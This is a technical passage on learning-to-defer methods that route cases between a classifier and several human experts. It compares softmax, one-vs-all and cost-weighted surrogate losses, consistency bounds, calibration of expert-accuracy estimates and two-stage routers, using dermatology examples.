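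$$-a\log\!\Big(w+\frac{1-w}{2}\Big)-(1-a)\log\frac{1-w}{2}.$$

If the expert is right with probability $a$ above 0.5, the loss is smallest when her weight is $w=2a-1$. The system therefore defers to her only if $a$ is above 0.75, although it should defer whenever $a$ is above 0.5. If she is right 70% of the time, for example, her weight is 0.4, so the classifier answers instead and is right on only half of these cases, and more data won't change that.

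A weight of 0.4 on the expert is exactly right for blending, because it gives her answer a probability of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which matches her accuracy. The classifier has to keep some of the weight to cover the cases where she is wrong, so the most accurate party doesn't always get the largest weight.

Mozannar and Sontag had already found an inconsistency in a different mixture loss for a single expert. That loss extends the approach of Madras and colleagues to more than two labels. It weighs the classifier's log loss against the expert's error rate, and the two are on different scales. When two labels are equally likely, the classifier's expected log loss can't fall below 0.69. An expert who is right 40% of the time has an error rate of 0.60, so the system would defer to her even though a coin toss would do better. In Mozannar and Sontag's test on CIFAR-10, the bias favoured the classifier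 instead. Its training loss fell towards zero while the expert's loss stayed constant, and the system learned never to defer.

### Deferral as extra classes

Verma and colleagues extended Mozannar and Sontag's extra "defer" label from one expert to $J$ experts. For each case, the network produces $K+J$ scores, with $g_1,\dots,g_K$ for the labels and $g_{K+1},\dots,g_{K+J}$ for the experts. With three diagnoses and three dermatologists, it produces six scores.

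If the highest score belongs to a label, the classifier answers with that label, and if it belongs to expert $j$, the system sends the case to her. An existing classifier needs only $J$ more outputs in its last layer and a new loss. Mozannar and Sontag also tried computing the deferral score with a separate network and got identical results.

Ordinary classification has one correct class per case, but a model that can also defer to experts may have several correct options. If a lesion is a melanoma and two dermatologists diagnosed it as one, the model would be right to answer "melanoma" or to defer to either dermatologist.

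Mozannar and Sontag used cost-sensitive learning, in which every option has its own cost. Their general loss is the sum of the log losses of all the options, each weighted by the highest cost minus that option's cost. When wrong options have a cost of 1 and correct options have a cost of 0, the correct options get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0.

### The softmax loss

The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one:

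$$q_i(x)=\frac{e^{g_i(x)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K+J}e^{g_l(x)}}.$$

The softmax loss of Verma and colleagues for one record is

$$L_{\text{softmax}}=-\log q_y(x)-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf{1}[m_j=y]\,\log q_{K+j}(x).$$

The first term falls as the true label's share grows, and the second falls as each correct expert's share grows. An expert who was wrong has no term, but her share shrinks as the correct options gain share.

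To prove consistency, Verma and colleagues average the loss over everything that can happen on a case $x$. The true label is $k$ with probability $\eta_k$, and expert $j$ is right with probability $\alpha_j$, so the average is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\log q_k-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\alpha_j\log q_{K+j}.$$

This function is convex in the scores, so setting its derivatives to zero gives the minimum. The best shares are

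$$q_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+\sum_{i}\alpha_i},\qquad q_{K+j}=\frac{\alpha_j}{1+\sum_{i}\alpha_i}.$$

All the shares have the same denominator, so the largest share belongs to whichever class probability or expert accuracy is largest. The optimal rule is therefore to predict the class or defer to the expert with the highest score.

### The one-vs-all loss

The second loss treats each score as the answer to a separate yes-or-no question. For a label, the question is whether it is the true one, and for an expert, whether she is right. With the logistic loss $\phi(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$, which is small when $t$ is large and positive, the loss for one record is

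$$L_{\text{OvA}}=\phi(g_y)+\sum_{k\neq y}\phi(-g_k)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(\mathbf{1}[m_j=y]\,\phi(g_{K+j})+\mathbf{1}[m_j\neq y]\,\phi(-g_{K+j})\Big).$$

The first term rewards a high score for the true label, and the second rewards low scores for all other labels. The last sum rewards a high score for each expert who was right and a low score for each who was wrong. As before, the system picks the label or expert with the highest score.

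Here the consistency proof splits the average loss into $K+J$ yes-or-no problems. If the answer is yes with probability $p$, the logistic loss is smallest at the score $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This score rises with $p$ in the same way for labels and experts, so the highest score again marks the option most likely to be right. The proof covers any two-outcome loss whose minimum determines the true probability in this way. Like the softmax proof, it assumes the model can represent any function of $x$.

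The table shows the best possible scores under both losses for the dark, uneven lesion from the first section, ignoring consultation costs.

| Option | Probability of being right | Softmax share | One-vs-all score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "melanoma" | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Answer "benign mole" | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.85 |
| Answer "benign keratosis" | 0.15 | 0.05 | −1.73 |
| Pigmented-lesion specialist | 0.85 | 0.27 | 1.73 |
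| Generalist | 0.74 | 0.23 | 1.05 |
| Specialist in non-pigmented cancers | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

A router trained with either loss sends the photograph to the pigmented-lesion specialist. With the one-vs-all loss, an expert's estimated accuracy depends on her score alone, while with the softmax loss it also depends on the other experts' shares.

One-vs-all training treats each of the $K$ labels as a separate yes-or-no question, so an imperfectly trained model can give two diagnoses a probability above one half even though only one is true. Montreuil and colleagues avoid this by using an ordinary softmax over the labels and keeping a separate yes-or-no question for each expert. Their loss is the classifier's usual log loss plus a weighted average of the $J$ expert terms. Minimizing it gives the true class probabilities and expert accuracies.

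### Both losses on one record

In one example, a record has two possible labels and three experts, all dermatologists. The lesion is a melanoma, which the first two dermatologists identified and the third did not. The five scores, one for each label and each expert, all start at zero.

Under the softmax loss, every option has a share of 1/5. The true label and the two correct experts contribute $\ln 5$ each, so the loss is $3\ln 5\approx 4.83$. Under the one-vs-all loss, each of the five questions contributes $\phi(0)=\ln 2$, for a total of $5\ln 2\approx 3.47$. The two totals are on different scales, so the smaller one doesn't indicate a better fit.

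One step of gradient descent on the scores, with a step size of 1, changes them as follows.

| Option | Correct? | Change under softmax loss | Change under one-vs-all loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "melanoma" | yes | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Answer "not melanoma" | no | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Dermatologist 1 | yes | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Dermatologist 2 | yes | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Dermatologist 3 | no | −0.6 | −0.5 |

The softmax loss falls to 3.95 and the one-vs-all loss to 2.37. The three correct options are still tied, because one record can't show which is most reliable. Their scores separate over many similar records, because training raises the scores of the more accurate options more often.

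If the second dermatologist had been wrong, the true label's score would have risen by 0.6 under the softmax loss, but still by 0.5 under the one-vs-all loss. So with the softmax loss, the experts' answers affect how strongly the classifier learns from a record, and this effect grows with the number of experts.

### A general family with costs

The softmax loss counts only mistakes. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, derive a wider family of losses in which deferring to expert $j$ has a cost $c_j(x,y)$ that can depend on the case and its label. Let $a$ be the option the system picks. They rewrite the system's loss on a record as

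$$\mathbf{1}[a\neq y]+\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\,\mathbf{1}[a\neq K+j]-\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j).$$

If the system defers to expert 2, for example, the first term is 1 and the two sums cancel except for $-(1-c_2)$, which leaves $c_2$. If it picks a label, the sums cancel completely, leaving the usual loss of 1 for a mistake.

The last sum doesn't depend on the model, so training can ignore it. Each remaining indicator is the error count of an ordinary classification problem with $K+J$ classes. Replacing it with any standard smooth loss $\ell$ for such problems gives

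$$L=\ell(g,y)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\,\ell(g,K+j).$$

When $\ell$ is the log loss and $c_j$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the softmax loss. Other choices of $\ell$ give new losses, some of which are less sensitive to badly misclassified records.

The cost can include a consultation fee $\beta_j$, giving $c_j=\mathbf{1}[m_j\neq y]+\beta_j$. Expert $j$'s average weight in the loss is then $\alpha_j-\beta_j$, her accuracy minus her fee. With the fees from the first section, the three dermatologists' weights on the dark lesion are 0.70, 0.72 and 0.58, so the case correctly goes to the generalist. But the cost is now 1.15 when the pigmented-lesion specialist is wrong, and the theory assumes costs between 0 and 1. Mao and colleagues nevertheless use costs of this form in some of their experiments.

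Those experiments used neural networks of different sizes as the experts. On CIFAR-10, system accuracy rose from 73.3% with one expert to 77.1% with two and 78.7% with three. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it rose from 92.1% to 93.2% and then 93.5%. With base fees, the third expert added only 0.14 points on CIFAR-10. The main tables don't compare the method with a rival loss or a classifier working alone, so they show that it can use extra experts but not that it does so better than other methods.

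### What training together gains

Mozannar and Sontag point out that a simpler method than joint training is also consistent. A service can train the classifier on the labels, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and defer to the expert when the second model's confidence is higher than the classifier's. Consistency alone is therefore not a reason to train the classifier and router together. The case for joint training depends on models and data being limited.

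Their illustration has two groups of cases. An expert handles the first group perfectly. A straight boundary separates the labels in the second group but not in the first. A linear classifier trained on all the cases would fit a compromise between the groups and might do badly on both. If it were fitted to the second group and the router sent the first to the expert, the system would do as well as possible.

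They tested this idea with linear models on 200 simulated problems with ten input features, adding a factor that reduces the weight of the label term on records where the expert was right. With the factor at zero, so that the classifier learned labels only from the expert's mistakes, the jointly trained system was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than one with separately trained parts. With the factor at one, which is the original loss, it was no better than separate training.

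The original loss did help when data were scarce. In a CIFAR-10 test with a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes, training with it on 2,000 images gave 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this to fitting one network instead of two. With the full training set, the average advantage across different experts was about one percentage point.

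### Guarantees for a restricted model

In practice, training stops before the surrogate loss reaches its minimum, and the model can't represent every function. For this situation, Mao and colleagues prove $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bounds, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of functions the model can represent.

The simplest version applies when some model in the set reaches the lowest surrogate loss that any function could. Let $\varepsilon$ be the gap between the trained model's average surrogate loss and that minimum. For the softmax loss, the system error exceeds the best error in the set by at most

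$$\sqrt{2}\,(J+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

With three experts and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the bound is 0.057, so the system is within 5.7 percentage points of the best possible accuracy. When the costs count only mistakes, a tighter constant that Montreuil and colleagues cite, $\sqrt{2(J+1)}$, reduces the bound to 2.8 points. With either constant, the surrogate loss must be extremely close to its minimum for the bound to be informative about accuracy.

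If the set doesn't contain such a model, the bound includes an extra term, the minimizability gap. This is the lowest average loss that one model can achieve over all cases, minus the average of the lowest losses it could achieve if it were refitted to each case separately. For example, a linear model might be able to produce the right scores for any single photograph but not for all photographs at once. Further training can't remove this gap, so the guarantee stays weaker.

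Mao and colleagues combine the bounds with a standard measure of how easily a set of models can fit noise. This gives a guarantee for a finite training set, which they believe is the first for several experts. The guarantee becomes looser as the pool of experts grows, although a larger pool may lower the best achievable error.

### When a perfect policy exists

Despite these bounds, minimising the surrogate loss over a set of models may not find a policy with no system errors, even if some model in the set would make none. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) report in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* that neither the losses of Verma and colleagues nor their own 2023 family guarantees this, because the minimizability gap can remain even when a perfect policy exists.

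The record with two correct dermatologists suggests why. Any one of the three correct options would give the right diagnosis, but the softmax loss adds the log losses of all three, and their shares can't sum to more than one. The loss therefore can't fall below $3\ln 3\approx 3.30$, its value when each share is one third. A restricted model may reduce its loss by balancing the shares on such records while making mistakes on others.

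The 2025 paper gives a new family that has the missing property, under mild conditions, for model sets in which all the scores can be multiplied by any constant. In the version for which the paper also proves an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound, if costs count only mistakes, the loss simplifies to

$$L=1-\Big(q_y+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf{1}[m_j=y]\,q_{K+j}\Big).$$

This loss is the chance of an error if the system picked an option at random according to its shares. For the record above, it starts at 0.4 and falls to zero once the three correct options together hold all the share, however they split it. Multiplying the scores by a large constant puts nearly all the share on the top option, which brings the loss close to the actual error count.

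The loss is also hard to train with because it is so close to the error count. Montreuil and colleagues show that its gradient nearly vanishes when the correct options have very little share, which is when the model most needs correcting. In their CIFAR-10 tests with 8 to 32 simulated experts, a system trained on this loss was 70.3% accurate. Its classifier was right on only about 11% of the images, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, while a classifier trained alone reached about 91%.

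### Accuracy with two to ten experts

Verma and colleagues compared their two losses with the mixture method on classifying skin lesions in HAM10000, galaxy shapes in 10,000 images from Galaxy Zoo, and hate speech in a collection of tweets. They trained on 60% of each dataset, tested on 20%, and repeated every run with three random seeds. The baselines included a classifier alone and the best single expert.

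The pool grew from two experts to ten, and those added later were mostly better. On HAM10000, the first simulated expert guessed at random. The second was right on 25% of malignant lesions and 15% of benign ones, and the third was better on benign lesions than malignant ones. Next came specialists in a single diagnosis, who were right 50% to 75% of the time on that diagnosis and 15% of the time on the others. The eighth expert was a neural network that also saw details such as the patient's age and sex, and the last two were simulated dermatologists set to be right 80% of the time. For galaxies and tweets, the researchers used human annotations and made some experts worse by changing their answers or replacing them with random ones.

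On hate speech, the three methods performed about equally well. On HAM10000 and Galaxy Zoo, the one-vs-all loss was clearly more accurate than the other two methods, and it was never less accurate than the classifier alone. The softmax loss and the mixture method were both less accurate than the classifier alone at some pool sizes.

The optimal rule would never fall below this baseline. The mixture might have failed because it is inconsistent, but the softmax loss is consistent, so its failure must come from conditions the proof excludes, such as limited data or imperfect training. System accuracy alone doesn't show whether the classifier became worse or the router deferred to the wrong people. Verma and colleagues suggest that the one-vs-all loss may have done better because its estimates of the experts' accuracy were better calibrated.

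The one-vs-all loss is not always more accurate than the softmax loss. In a CIFAR-10 simulation, Verma and colleagues filled the pool with copies of one expert who was right 70% of the time on five classes and guessed on the rest. The one-vs-all loss was more accurate with up to 12 copies, but the softmax loss was with 20.

Montreuil and colleagues later compared six losses, including both of these, on their own CIFAR-10 test. Only their own loss, which combines one softmax for the labels with separate questions for the experts, beat a classifier working alone at every pool size. The gain was about one percentage point, from roughly 91% to 92%.

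## Estimating how likely each expert is to be right

A router that just picks the highest score only needs the scores to be in the right order. Most services also need an estimate of how likely each expert is to be right. Some loss functions make that probability easy to read off the scores, some distort it, and at least one doesn't provide it.

### What a ranking leaves out

For the dark, uneven lesion in the earlier examples, the ideal softmax shares are 0.27 for the pigmented-lesion specialist and 0.23 for the generalist. Suppose consulting the specialist costs 0.10 and consulting the generalist costs 0.02. The specialist's accuracy minus the cost is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, and the generalist's is 0.74 − 0.02 = 0.72, so the specialist should get the case. The shares rank the two experts correctly but are not on the same scale as accuracy, so subtracting the same costs from them gives 0.17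 and 0.21, which wrongly sends the case to the generalist.

A service can include the cost of consulting each expert in the training loss, as Mao and colleagues do, but then it has to retrain whenever a cost changes. If it has an estimate of each expert's accuracy, it can subtract the new costs from those estimates instead.

The comparison with the classifier also needs a common scale, especially if the service trained the two parts separately. People may also want to know why the system chose a particular dermatologist. "Right on about 85% of lesions like this one" is a more useful explanation than a share of 0.27, which means little on its own.

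The 2025 loss of Mao, Mohri and Zhong identifies the best option but doesn't rank the others. Its average is linear in the shares, so at the minimum the best option holds the whole share. If the best expert is on leave, these shares don't show who is second best. Montreuil and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't recover the experts' accuracies and that its gradient doesn't favour one correct expert over another.

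### Expected calibration error

Let $\hat\alpha_j(x)$ be the system's estimate of expert $j$'s accuracy on case $x$. Stated formally, calibration means that, for every value $c$,

$$\Pr(m_j=y\mid \hat\alpha_j(x)=c)=c.$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between the two sides. Few cases share exactly the same estimate, so in practice researchers sort the cases into bins of similar estimates and compute

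$$\text{ECE}=\sum_i b_i\,|p_i-c_i|,$$

where $b_i$ is the proportion of cases in bin $i$, $p_i$ is their average estimate, and $c_i$ is the proportion that the expert got right.

Suppose the generalist has answered 100 test photographs. The average estimate is 0.90 on 50 of them, and she is right on 41 (0.82). It is 0.70 on another 30, and she is right on 21 (0.70). It is 0.50 on the last 20, and she is right on 12 (0.60). The ECE is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, or 6%. The overall average estimate (76%) is only 2 percentage points above her overall accuracy (74%), because the overestimates in the first group and the underestimates in the last partly cancel.

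An estimate can have a low ECE without being useful. Assigning every case the expert's overall accuracy can give an ECE of zero, but it doesn't show which cases the expert is more likely to get right. Some of a high ECE can also be noise. If 300 answers are spread evenly over 15 bins, each bin has only 20. For an expert who is right about 70% of the time, chance alone would make each bin's observed accuracy differ from the true rate by about 8 percentage points on average, so even perfect estimates would have an ECE of around 8%.

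### Recovering accuracies from the softmax loss

At the minimum of the softmax loss, expert $j$'s share is

$$q_{K+j}=\frac{\alpha_j}{1+S},\qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^{J}\alpha_i.$$

Adding up the experts' shares gives $S/(1+S)$. The rest, $1/(1+S)$, is the total share of the labels. Dividing the expert's share by this remainder cancels the normalising term $1+S$ and leaves her accuracy:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{q_{K+j}}{1-\sum_{i=1}^{J}q_{K+i}}.$$

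For the dark lesion, the specialist's share is 0.266 and the three labels together hold 0.313, so her accuracy is 0.266/0.313 = 0.85.

The normalising term depends on every expert in the pool. An expert who is right 90% of the time has a share of 0.47 when she is the only expert. If nine identical experts join her, her share falls to 0.09, although neither her accuracy nor the optimal rule has changed.

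### How one error spreads

A trained network's shares are never exactly ideal. For example, if two dermatologists have true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80 on some kind of lesion, the normalising term is 2.70, so their ideal shares are 0.333 and 0.296, and the labels get the remaining 0.370. A trained network might give the first dermatologist 0.05 too much and the labels 0.05 too little.

| | Ideal share | Ideal estimate | Share with the error | Estimate with the error |
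|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist 1 | 0.333 | 0.90 | 0.383 | 1.20 |
| Dermatologist 2 | 0.296 | 0.80 | 0.296 | 0.92 |
| All labels together | 0.370 | | 0.320 | |

The first estimate is not a valid probability, and the second is valid but wrong, even though the network's share for that dermatologist was exactly right. Verma and colleagues point out both defects in the method, which sets no upper limit on the estimate and lets an error in one expert's share affect the estimates for all the others.

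The two dermatologists are still ranked correctly, but the comparison with the classifier may be wrong. Suppose the classifier is right on 85% of these lesions and the first dermatologist is away. The classifier should answer, because the second dermatologist is right on only 80%. But if the second dermatologist's accuracy is estimated at 0.92, the policy sends the case to that dermatologist instead.

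The same absolute error does more damage in a larger pool. With two experts who are both 80% accurate, an extra 0.01 on one share raises that expert's estimate from 0.80 to 0.85. With ten such experts it raises the estimate to 0.98, and the other nine estimates rise to 0.88. (Part of the reason is that the shares are smaller, so 0.01 is a larger fraction of each.)

The problem arises even with one expert. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) gives the example of two equally likely labels and an expert who is always right. The ideal shares are 1/4 for each label and 1/2 for the expert. Since no expert can be more accurate than this one, the expert's share should never exceed one half, but the softmax function allows it to.

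Capping the estimates at 1 makes them valid probabilities but doesn't make them accurate. The first dermatologist's estimate falls from 1.20 to 1.00, which is still 0.10 too high, and the second's stays at 0.92. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that choosing a better cap would require knowing the expert's accuracy, which is the quantity to be estimated.

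### Estimates that stay between 0 and 1

With the one-vs-all loss, recovery takes one step. The sigmoid function turns each expert's score into a probability:

$$\hat\alpha_j(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g_{K+j}(x)}}.$$

The specialist's ideal score of 1.73 gives 0.85. The result always lies between 0 and 1, and an error in one expert's score leaves the other estimates alone. (The scores still come from one network, so training can link them indirectly.)

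Cao and colleagues proved that symmetry in the loss, rather than the softmax function, causes the difference. A symmetric loss treats "defer" as interchangeable with any label. Because a label can have a probability of 0.9, such a loss must also be able to fit a deferral share of 0.9, which no real expert could produce. Their theorem covers every consistent symmetric loss that, like the softmax loss, adds a term for deferral when the expert is right. If accuracies can be recovered from such a loss at all, the recovery formula has no upper limit, and any bounded version only replaces its invalid values. The ordinary one-vs-all classification loss has the same defect when a deferral term is added in this way. The one-vs-all loss for deferral avoids it by handling the experts' scores differently from the labels' scores.

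Cao and colleagues then built an asymmetric softmax. The labels get an ordinary softmax of their own, so their probabilities add up to one. For the experts, let $R$ be the sum of $e^{g_k}$ over all labels except the one with the highest score. In the multi-expert version, the estimate is

$$\hat\alpha_j(x)=\frac{e^{g_{K+j}(x)}}{e^{g_{K+j}(x)}+R(x)}.$$

The expert's formula leaves out the top label, but that label's own probability can be written in the same form, $e^{g_{\text{top}}}/(e^{g_{\text{top}}}+R)$. The two formulas differ only in the score, so the higher score always gives the higher probability, and the system can still route by the highest score. The training loss is the log loss on the true label plus a yes-or-no log loss for each expert. Minimising it gives the true class probabilities and expert accuracies without having to undo a normalising term.

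The experts' estimates are still linked to the labels' scores through $R$. On the dark lesion, if the scores are scaled so that the labels' exponentials equal their probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, then $R$ is 0.45 and the specialist's exponential must be 2.55 to give 0.85. If an error in the two lower labels raises $R$ to 0.60, her estimate falls to 0.81 and the generalist's falls from 0.74 to 0.68. Montreuil and colleagues show that errors in the experts' estimates also disturb the labels' scores during training. They avoid the link by keeping the classifier's scores entirely separate from the experts' scores.

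### Calibration in simulations

Verma and colleagues tested the softmax and one-vs-all losses on CIFAR-10, lowering any estimate above 1 to 1. Their first simulation used the pool of identical experts described in the previous section. As the pool grew from 4 to 20 experts, the average expected calibration error (ECE) stayed at about 2% with the one-vs-all loss and was about 4.5% with the softmax loss.

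The second simulation tested whether changes in some experts' accuracy distort the estimate for another. One of four experts always guessed, while the accuracy of the other three on five of the classes rose from 20% to 95%. With the one-vs-all loss, the guesser's estimate stayed well calibrated. With the softmax loss, its calibration error rose almost in step with the other experts' accuracy, apart from a dip when that accuracy reached 80%. Verma and colleagues regard this as a safety problem, because users see a better-than-chance estimate for someone who is guessing.

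The normalising term helps to explain the result. On an image from those five classes, a guesser with 10% accuracy should have a share of 0.059 when the other experts are 20% accurate, but only 0.025 when they are 95% accurate. As the other experts improve, the network has to estimate a smaller share, and an error in that share has a larger effect after division.

On the skin-lesion, galaxy and hate-speech data, the one-vs-all loss again had the lowest calibration error. The mixture method of Hemmer and colleagues was extremely poorly calibrated. Its weights must sum to one, so they cannot directly represent three experts who are each right 95% of the time.

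### When better calibration does not improve accuracy

In the simulation with identical experts, the one-vs-all loss was better calibrated than the softmax loss at every pool size, but it was less accurate with 20 experts. The router picks the option with the highest estimate, and that option can stay the same even when all the estimates are too high. Because the experts were identical, better estimates also could not help the router choose among them.

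Cao and colleagues' tests with one expert show the same mismatch. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs on data that include real people's answers. ImageNet-16H contains photographs with added noise.

| Data | ECE: softmax | ECE: one-vs-all | ECE: asymmetric | System error: softmax | System error: one-vs-all | System error: asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 6.64 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 3.82 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
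| Hate speech | 3.95 | 1.73 | 1.53 | 8.65 | 9.64 | 8.06 |
| Chest X-rays | 6.69 | 3.98 | 3.87 | 10.33 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| ImageNet-16H | 22.92 | 11.57 | 8.13 | 15.08 | 14.17 | 12.59 |

On hate speech, the one-vs-all loss had less than half the calibration error of the softmax loss, but its error rate was about one percentage point higher. The asymmetric softmax had the lowest figures in every row, although it barely beat one-vs-all on the chest X-rays. On ImageNet-16H, even its estimates were off by 8 points on average, which is more than many consultation costs.

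Calibration affected the experts' workload more than the system's error. On CIFAR-10H, the system deferred 59% of the images when trained with the softmax loss and 6% when trained with the asymmetric softmax, with nearly the same error. If the labels' total share is too small, every expert's estimated chance of being right is too high by the same factor, so the system still ranks the experts correctly but consults them too often.

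Cao and colleagues also simulated an expert on CIFAR-100 who was right 75% of the time on some classes and guessed on the rest. When the expert knew 20 classes, the calibration error was 5.07% with the softmax loss and 4.34% with the asymmetric softmax. When the expert knew 60, the errors were 18.70% and 5.58%. This fits the algebra, because dividing by the labels' share magnifies errors most where the expert is good.

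### Experts with short records

An estimate that a dermatologist has a 70% chance of being right can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. The lesions may be hard to diagnose, so that even a dermatologist with a long record gets three in ten wrong, or the service may have seen too few of her answers to know how good she is. A dermatologist who was right on 7 of 10 cases and one who was right on 700 of 1,000 both have an observed accuracy of 70%, but the standard error is about 14 percentage points for the first and 1.4 for the second. None of the losses above distinguishes between them, because each produces a single number per expert.

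Even in large datasets, experts often have few recorded answers on similar cases, which are the ones that matter for estimating their accuracy. For example, a dermatologist with 200 recorded answers spread evenly over ten diagnoses has only 20 for each. If the dermatologist's accuracy on one diagnosis is 70%, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

The second kind of uncertainty doesn't matter for one isolated decision. A dermatologist who is equally likely to be 60% or 80% accurate will be right 70% of the time. It matters when the router picks the expert with the highest of several noisy estimates, because that expert has often just been lucky. If three dermatologists are all 70% accurate and have each answered ten cases, the best of their three records will show about 82% accuracy on average. A router that used this figure would choose that dermatologist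 over a classifier that is right 78% of the time.

Errors in these estimates can persist when the system learns from its own decisions. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that either answers a query or passes it to a queue of people, whom they assume to be always right. The system finds out whether the model's answer was correct only if it passes the query on. If early results make the model look better than it is, the system stops passing queries on and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate.

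Saketos and colleagues therefore replace the observed accuracy $\hat h$ with a cautious lower bound. After $N$ reviewed answers, and with $T$ rounds planned in total, the bound is the smallest accuracy $q$ for which

$$N\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat h,q)\le \log T+\log\log T.$$

Here $\mathrm{kl}(\hat h,q)$ is the relative entropy, which measures how badly an accuracy of $q$ fits the observed rate. With 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.09 after 7 correct answers out of 10 and 0.63 after 700 out of 1,000. A low bound makes the system consult people more and so gather the missing evidence.

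Their bound applies to the model's accuracy. For a dermatologist, the service would use an upper bound instead, because it gets evidence about her accuracy only by sending her cases, and a cautious lower bound would keep it from ever sending any to a newcomer. An optimistic upper bound would let it build up her record, but some patients would get worse answers in the meantime.

*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a mean and a variance for each expert's next forecast. In this model, consulting one expert also reduces the uncertainty about others whose forecasts are correlated with that expert's. If the correlation is 0.6, the other expert's variance falls by 36%, the square of the correlation. The system learns these correlations from an archive of every available expert's forecasts.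 It predicts numbers over time, so applying the idea to diagnoses would need a different model.

*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) describes a learner that is uncertain about both its task and an expert's competence. It updates its beliefs about both each time it observes the expert. It then estimates whether it would learn more about the best action from the expert's next result or from its own trial, so doubts about the expert reduce the value of watching her. The learner is choosing whom to learn from, which differs from choosing who should decide a case.

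A system can also handle unfamiliar experts by rarely deferring to them. In *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024), one version kept nearly 99% of cases for the classifier when it had no past answers from the expert. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) instead build a profile of each expert from only a few past answers.

### What recalibration can repair

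A service can correct estimates after training if it has held back some cases with known labels and expert answers. It fits a function that maps each raw estimate to the accuracy observed on those cases. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides every score by one number chosen on the held-out data. If a dermatologist's score of 2.20 corresponds to 90% but she is right on only 80% of such cases, dividing by about 1.6 lowers the estimate to 80%. Verma and colleagues mentioned this option for the one-vs-all loss but did not use it, because they wanted to compare the losses as trained.

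Recalibration works well against consistent overconfidence. Fitting a separate recalibration function for each expert can also change which expert ranks first on a case and whether the classifier should keep the case. The service should recalibrate before capping any estimates at 1, because capping makes raw estimates of 1.05 and 1.80 identical.

A correction that uses only the raw estimate can't separate cases that received the same one. If the system rates the generalist at 75% on both blurred and sharp photographs, and she is right on 60% of the blurred ones and 90% of the sharp ones, the corrected estimate is still 75% for both when the two kinds are equally common. With softmax estimates, the size of the error also depends on the other experts' shares, so a raw 0.92 might be correct for one lesion when it should be 0.80 for another. The correction can only return an average for the two.

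The correction also needs data from each expert. With only a few dozen held-out answers from an expert, it is safer to fit one or two parameters than a separate correction for every bin.

A corrected estimate can go out of date within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% by late morning. The paper also reports that nine CIFAR-10H annotators passed the dataset's attention checks, but their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. A deployed system can check an expert only on the cases it sends to that expert, so it may detect such a decline late or not at all.

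## Training a router for a model that is already fixed

A service often can't train its classifier and router together because the classifier already exists. A hospital may have bought a finished lesion classifier without the photographs it was trained on, and a firm may rely on a language model that it can't afford to retrain. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, cite the same two obstacles, computing costs and the privacy of the training data. Soen and colleagues add that a service may want to change how often it defers without retraining everything.

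Two-stage training leaves the classifier as it is and trains only the router. The service runs the classifier on labelled cases and records whether each answer was right, just as it does for the experts. The classifier becomes option 0 in a pool of $J+1$ options. Let $c_0$ be 1 if the classifier is wrong on a record and 0 if it is right, and let $c_j$ be the same for expert $j$, plus any fee. The system's loss on the record is the cost of whichever option the router picks:

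$$\ell=\sum_{j=0}^{J}c_j\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=j].$$

These records should come from cases that the classifier was not trained on. A classifier can be right on nearly all of its training images, so a router trained on those images would learn to send almost no cases to the experts.

### Weighting each option by the cost of the alternatives

When the router picks one option, it rejects the other $J$. Suppose each rejected option adds a penalty equal to the total cost of all options except that one. Cortes and colleagues show that these penalties sum to the cost of the chosen option plus an amount that the router can't affect. Subtracting the same number from every penalty doesn't change which choice has the lowest total, because the router always rejects exactly $J$ options.

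Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) build their two-stage loss on this kind of weighting. If $q_j$ is the softmax share of option $j$, the version with the log loss is

$$L=-\sum_{j=0}^{J}w_j\log q_j,\qquad w_j=\sum_{i\neq j}c_i-(J-1).$$

Take a photograph of a melanoma that the classifier called a mole. The pigmented-lesion specialist identified it and the generalist did not, so the costs are 1, 0 and 1. With two experts, the weights are

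$$w_{\text{classifier}}=0+1-1=0,\quad w_{\text{specialist}}=1+1-1=1,\quad w_{\text{generalist}}=1+0-1=0.$$

The loss is then the log loss with "specialist" as the correct answer. If the three scores start equal, the loss is $\ln 3\approx 1.10$. One gradient step of size 1 raises the specialist's score by 2/3 and lowers the other two by 1/3, which reduces the loss to 0.55.

Other records give different weights.

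| Who is right | Classifier | Specialist | Generalist | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
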